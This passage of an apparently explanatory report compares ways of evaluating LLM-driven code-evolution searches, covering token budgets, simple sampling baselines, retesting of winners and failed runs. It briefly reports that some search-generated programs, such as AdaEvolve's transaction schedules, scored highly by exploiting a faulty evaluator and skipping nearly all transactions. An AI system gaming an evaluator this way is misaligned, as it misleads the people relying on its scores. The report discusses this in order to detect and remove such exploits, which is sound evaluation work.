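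| Correct answers, each method judged by its own target | 165 of 176 | 165 of 176 |
| Average error against its own target | 0.22 points | 0.24 points |

The reference value in the first row uses the same weighted choice as SIREN, so it favours SIREN. When Zhang and colleagues used new data to check each method against the quantity it was meant to estimate, the two did equally well. Most of the apparent bias in the top prompt's score therefore came from comparing it with a quantity it wasn't meant to estimate, rather than from the winner's curse.

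SIREN is useful for reporting how a tuning procedure performs when the final choice is actually weighted. A team about to deploy one particular program can measure that program's performance more directly with a single test on untouched cases.

### Reporting by runs and iterations

A search method's result depends on how many runs it gets and how long each one lasts. Oved and colleagues recommend reporting the expected best score for every combination of the two. To calculate it from logs, they take each run's best score after a given number of iterations and apply the formula for the expected best of k runs.

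Suppose a team logs four runs of a scheduler search:

| Run | Best after 50 iterations | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| 2 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| 3 | 70 | 71 | 78 |
| 4 | 74 | 75 | 76 |

The expected best scores are:

| Number of runs | 50 iterations | 100 iterations | 200 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 73.3 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| 4 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 78.0 |

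With a budget of 200 iterations, one long run is the best choice here. It gives 75.5, compared with 74.3 for two runs of 100 and 74.0 for four runs of 50.

The best way to split a budget between runs and iterations differs widely between search programs. On the problem of assigning language models to servers, Oved and colleagues found that, at a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. A comparison using a single split could therefore favour either program, which is one reason rankings change with the number of runs.

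The table can't correct for a faulty evaluator. AdaEvolve's best split on the transaction problem was 38 runs of only 40 iterations each, but its high scores on that problem came from schedules that skipped nearly all the transactions. If scores are noisy, the team should also retest each run's winner before building the table, as Oved and colleagues did for the transaction problem.

### Equal budgets in tokens

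Comparing methods at the same number of iterations can give one far more computation than another. An evolutionary search puts earlier programs into its prompts, so each request is longer than one that contains only the task description. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, counted the tokens in the same kind of logs, covering 600 runs. An evolutionary candidate used about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, whereas a program written from the task description alone used 4,000 to 6,000. On one problem, one evolutionary method used 1.9 times as many tokens per candidate as another.

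They then compared evolution with independent sampling, which asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best. At equal tokens, sampling gets about six times as many attempts. A ratio above 1 means that evolution scored higher:

| Problem | Ratio at equal numbers of candidates | Ratio at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
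| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transactions, exploits removed | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Assigning models to servers | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Removing exploits mattered much more than the change of unit. Before that check, AdaEvolve's ratio on the transaction problem was 5.06 under both budgets.

Evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but even a small lead can matter. In circle packing, a 4% lead means scores of about 2.63 and 2.53, and mathematicians care about differences in the third decimal place. The comparison also stopped when the pool of sampled programs ran out, while evolution was still improving. With another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by 53–59% on Cloudcast with equal token budgets. Equal budgets make the comparison fairer, but the size of evolution's lead still depends on the problem and the model.

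### Simple baselines under fair comparison

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much complex search programs add under equal conditions. Their simpler baseline was independent sampling. In the other, sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, is shown a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score, and then writes another batch.

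They compared the baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and with AIDE, which was built for Kaggle competitions:

| Task | Budget | Compared with | Independent sampling as good or better | Sequential sampling as good or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Kaggle competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
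| Optimisation problems | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The mathematical result is closer than it looks, because two of the six problems credited to sequential sampling were ties. It won four and lost three. ShinkaEvolve also had only one run per problem. The simple methods didn't match AlphaEvolve on every problem. In eleven dimensions, both baselines found 438 touching spheres, while AlphaEvolve found 593, probably with a larger budget and more expert guidance.

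Some apparent differences between search programs came from the set-up. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing 26 circles contains expert hints, such as where to put the larger circles. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with these hints but in only one of three without them. On another problem, every method improved the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow more kinds of solution, every method reached 0.3482. A fair comparison therefore needs the same prompt and problem definition as well as the same budget.

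Gideoni and colleagues' most direct evidence for retesting comes from searches for better ways to use a small language model on a competition mathematics exam. The searches produced programs that call the model several times and combine its answers, and each program's score was an average of only three attempts at the exam. Every search winner's accuracy fell by more than 10% on the next year's exam, while that of a simple majority vote over the model's answers fell by only about 5%. Some of the drop was probably due to a harder exam, but the winners' scores also fell when the researchers retested them ten times on the original questions.

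After the retest, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling were indistinguishable. ShinkaEvolve's winner had a 49% chance of doing better than independent sampling's in a single attempt. Retesting the most promising candidates before choosing a winner let independent sampling find a better program, which did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. Retesting only the top 20% cost about half as much as testing every candidate thoroughly.

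Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 answers for the final score, or ten attempts at each of 30 questions. Repeating the questions reduces noise but not test-case error, because there are still only 30 different questions. They also recommend comparing candidates by how often one beats the other. In their example, one program always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The consistent program wins 90% of comparisons, but the other has a higher average (20.8%). Comparing by wins therefore doesn't suit a data centre that needs the best average.

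*FML-bench* (2026) reports a similar result for agents doing machine-learning research. Across 18 tasks, a simple hill-climber nearly matched the best of the more complex searches, and both did much better than the other four agents. Its analysis suggests that hill-climbing works well when improvements are common, and that broader searches help when improvements are rare.

### Failed runs

Researchers should also report how many runs failed and how they scored the failures. Au and colleagues ran AIDE ten times on each of nine competitions, and 17 of the 90 runs produced no valid submission. On one competition, the six successful runs averaged 0.969. Counting the four failures as zero would lower the average to 0.581.

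This may explain one of their largest improvements. They report that advice on tuning raised AIDE's average on that competition by up to 0.388, which is exactly the difference between 0.581 and 0.969. The advice may therefore have prevented failures without improving the successful programs. Preventing failures is useful, but readers need both the failure rate and the average of the successful runs to distinguish it from better tuning.

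### The cost of checking

Teams may object that all this testing takes too much computation. Much of it reuses work the search has already done, provided the search kept detailed logs:

| Task | New work needed |
|---|---|
| Expected best score by runs and iterations | None, if the logs contain every score |
| Comparison by tokens | None, if the logs contain token counts |
| SIREN's repeated splits | One test of each shortlisted candidate on new cases |
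| Checking old winners for exploits | Rerunning a few saved programs |
| Shortlist retest, final test and undoing edits | New tests, but no new search |
| Comparing search methods | New complete runs, unless enough are already logged |

In the scheduler example, the search replayed 30,000 workloads. Retesting the five finalists and the starting scheduler took 720 more, and the final test took 120, which together added less than 3%. When Oved and colleagues looked for exploits, they reran only programs that would have become a run's best valid result, which took about six tests per run instead of 200.

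Comparing whole search methods is much more expensive. Au and colleagues needed over a thousand two-hour runs to compare versions of their agents at ten seeds per competition, and estimated that using a leading model would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. Running a $20 search 16 times on each of Gideoni and colleagues' nine mathematical problems would cost $2,880 per method.

A team that can run the search only once can still test the winning program thoroughly and report how good it is, but it can't tell from that one run how often the search would find an equally good program.
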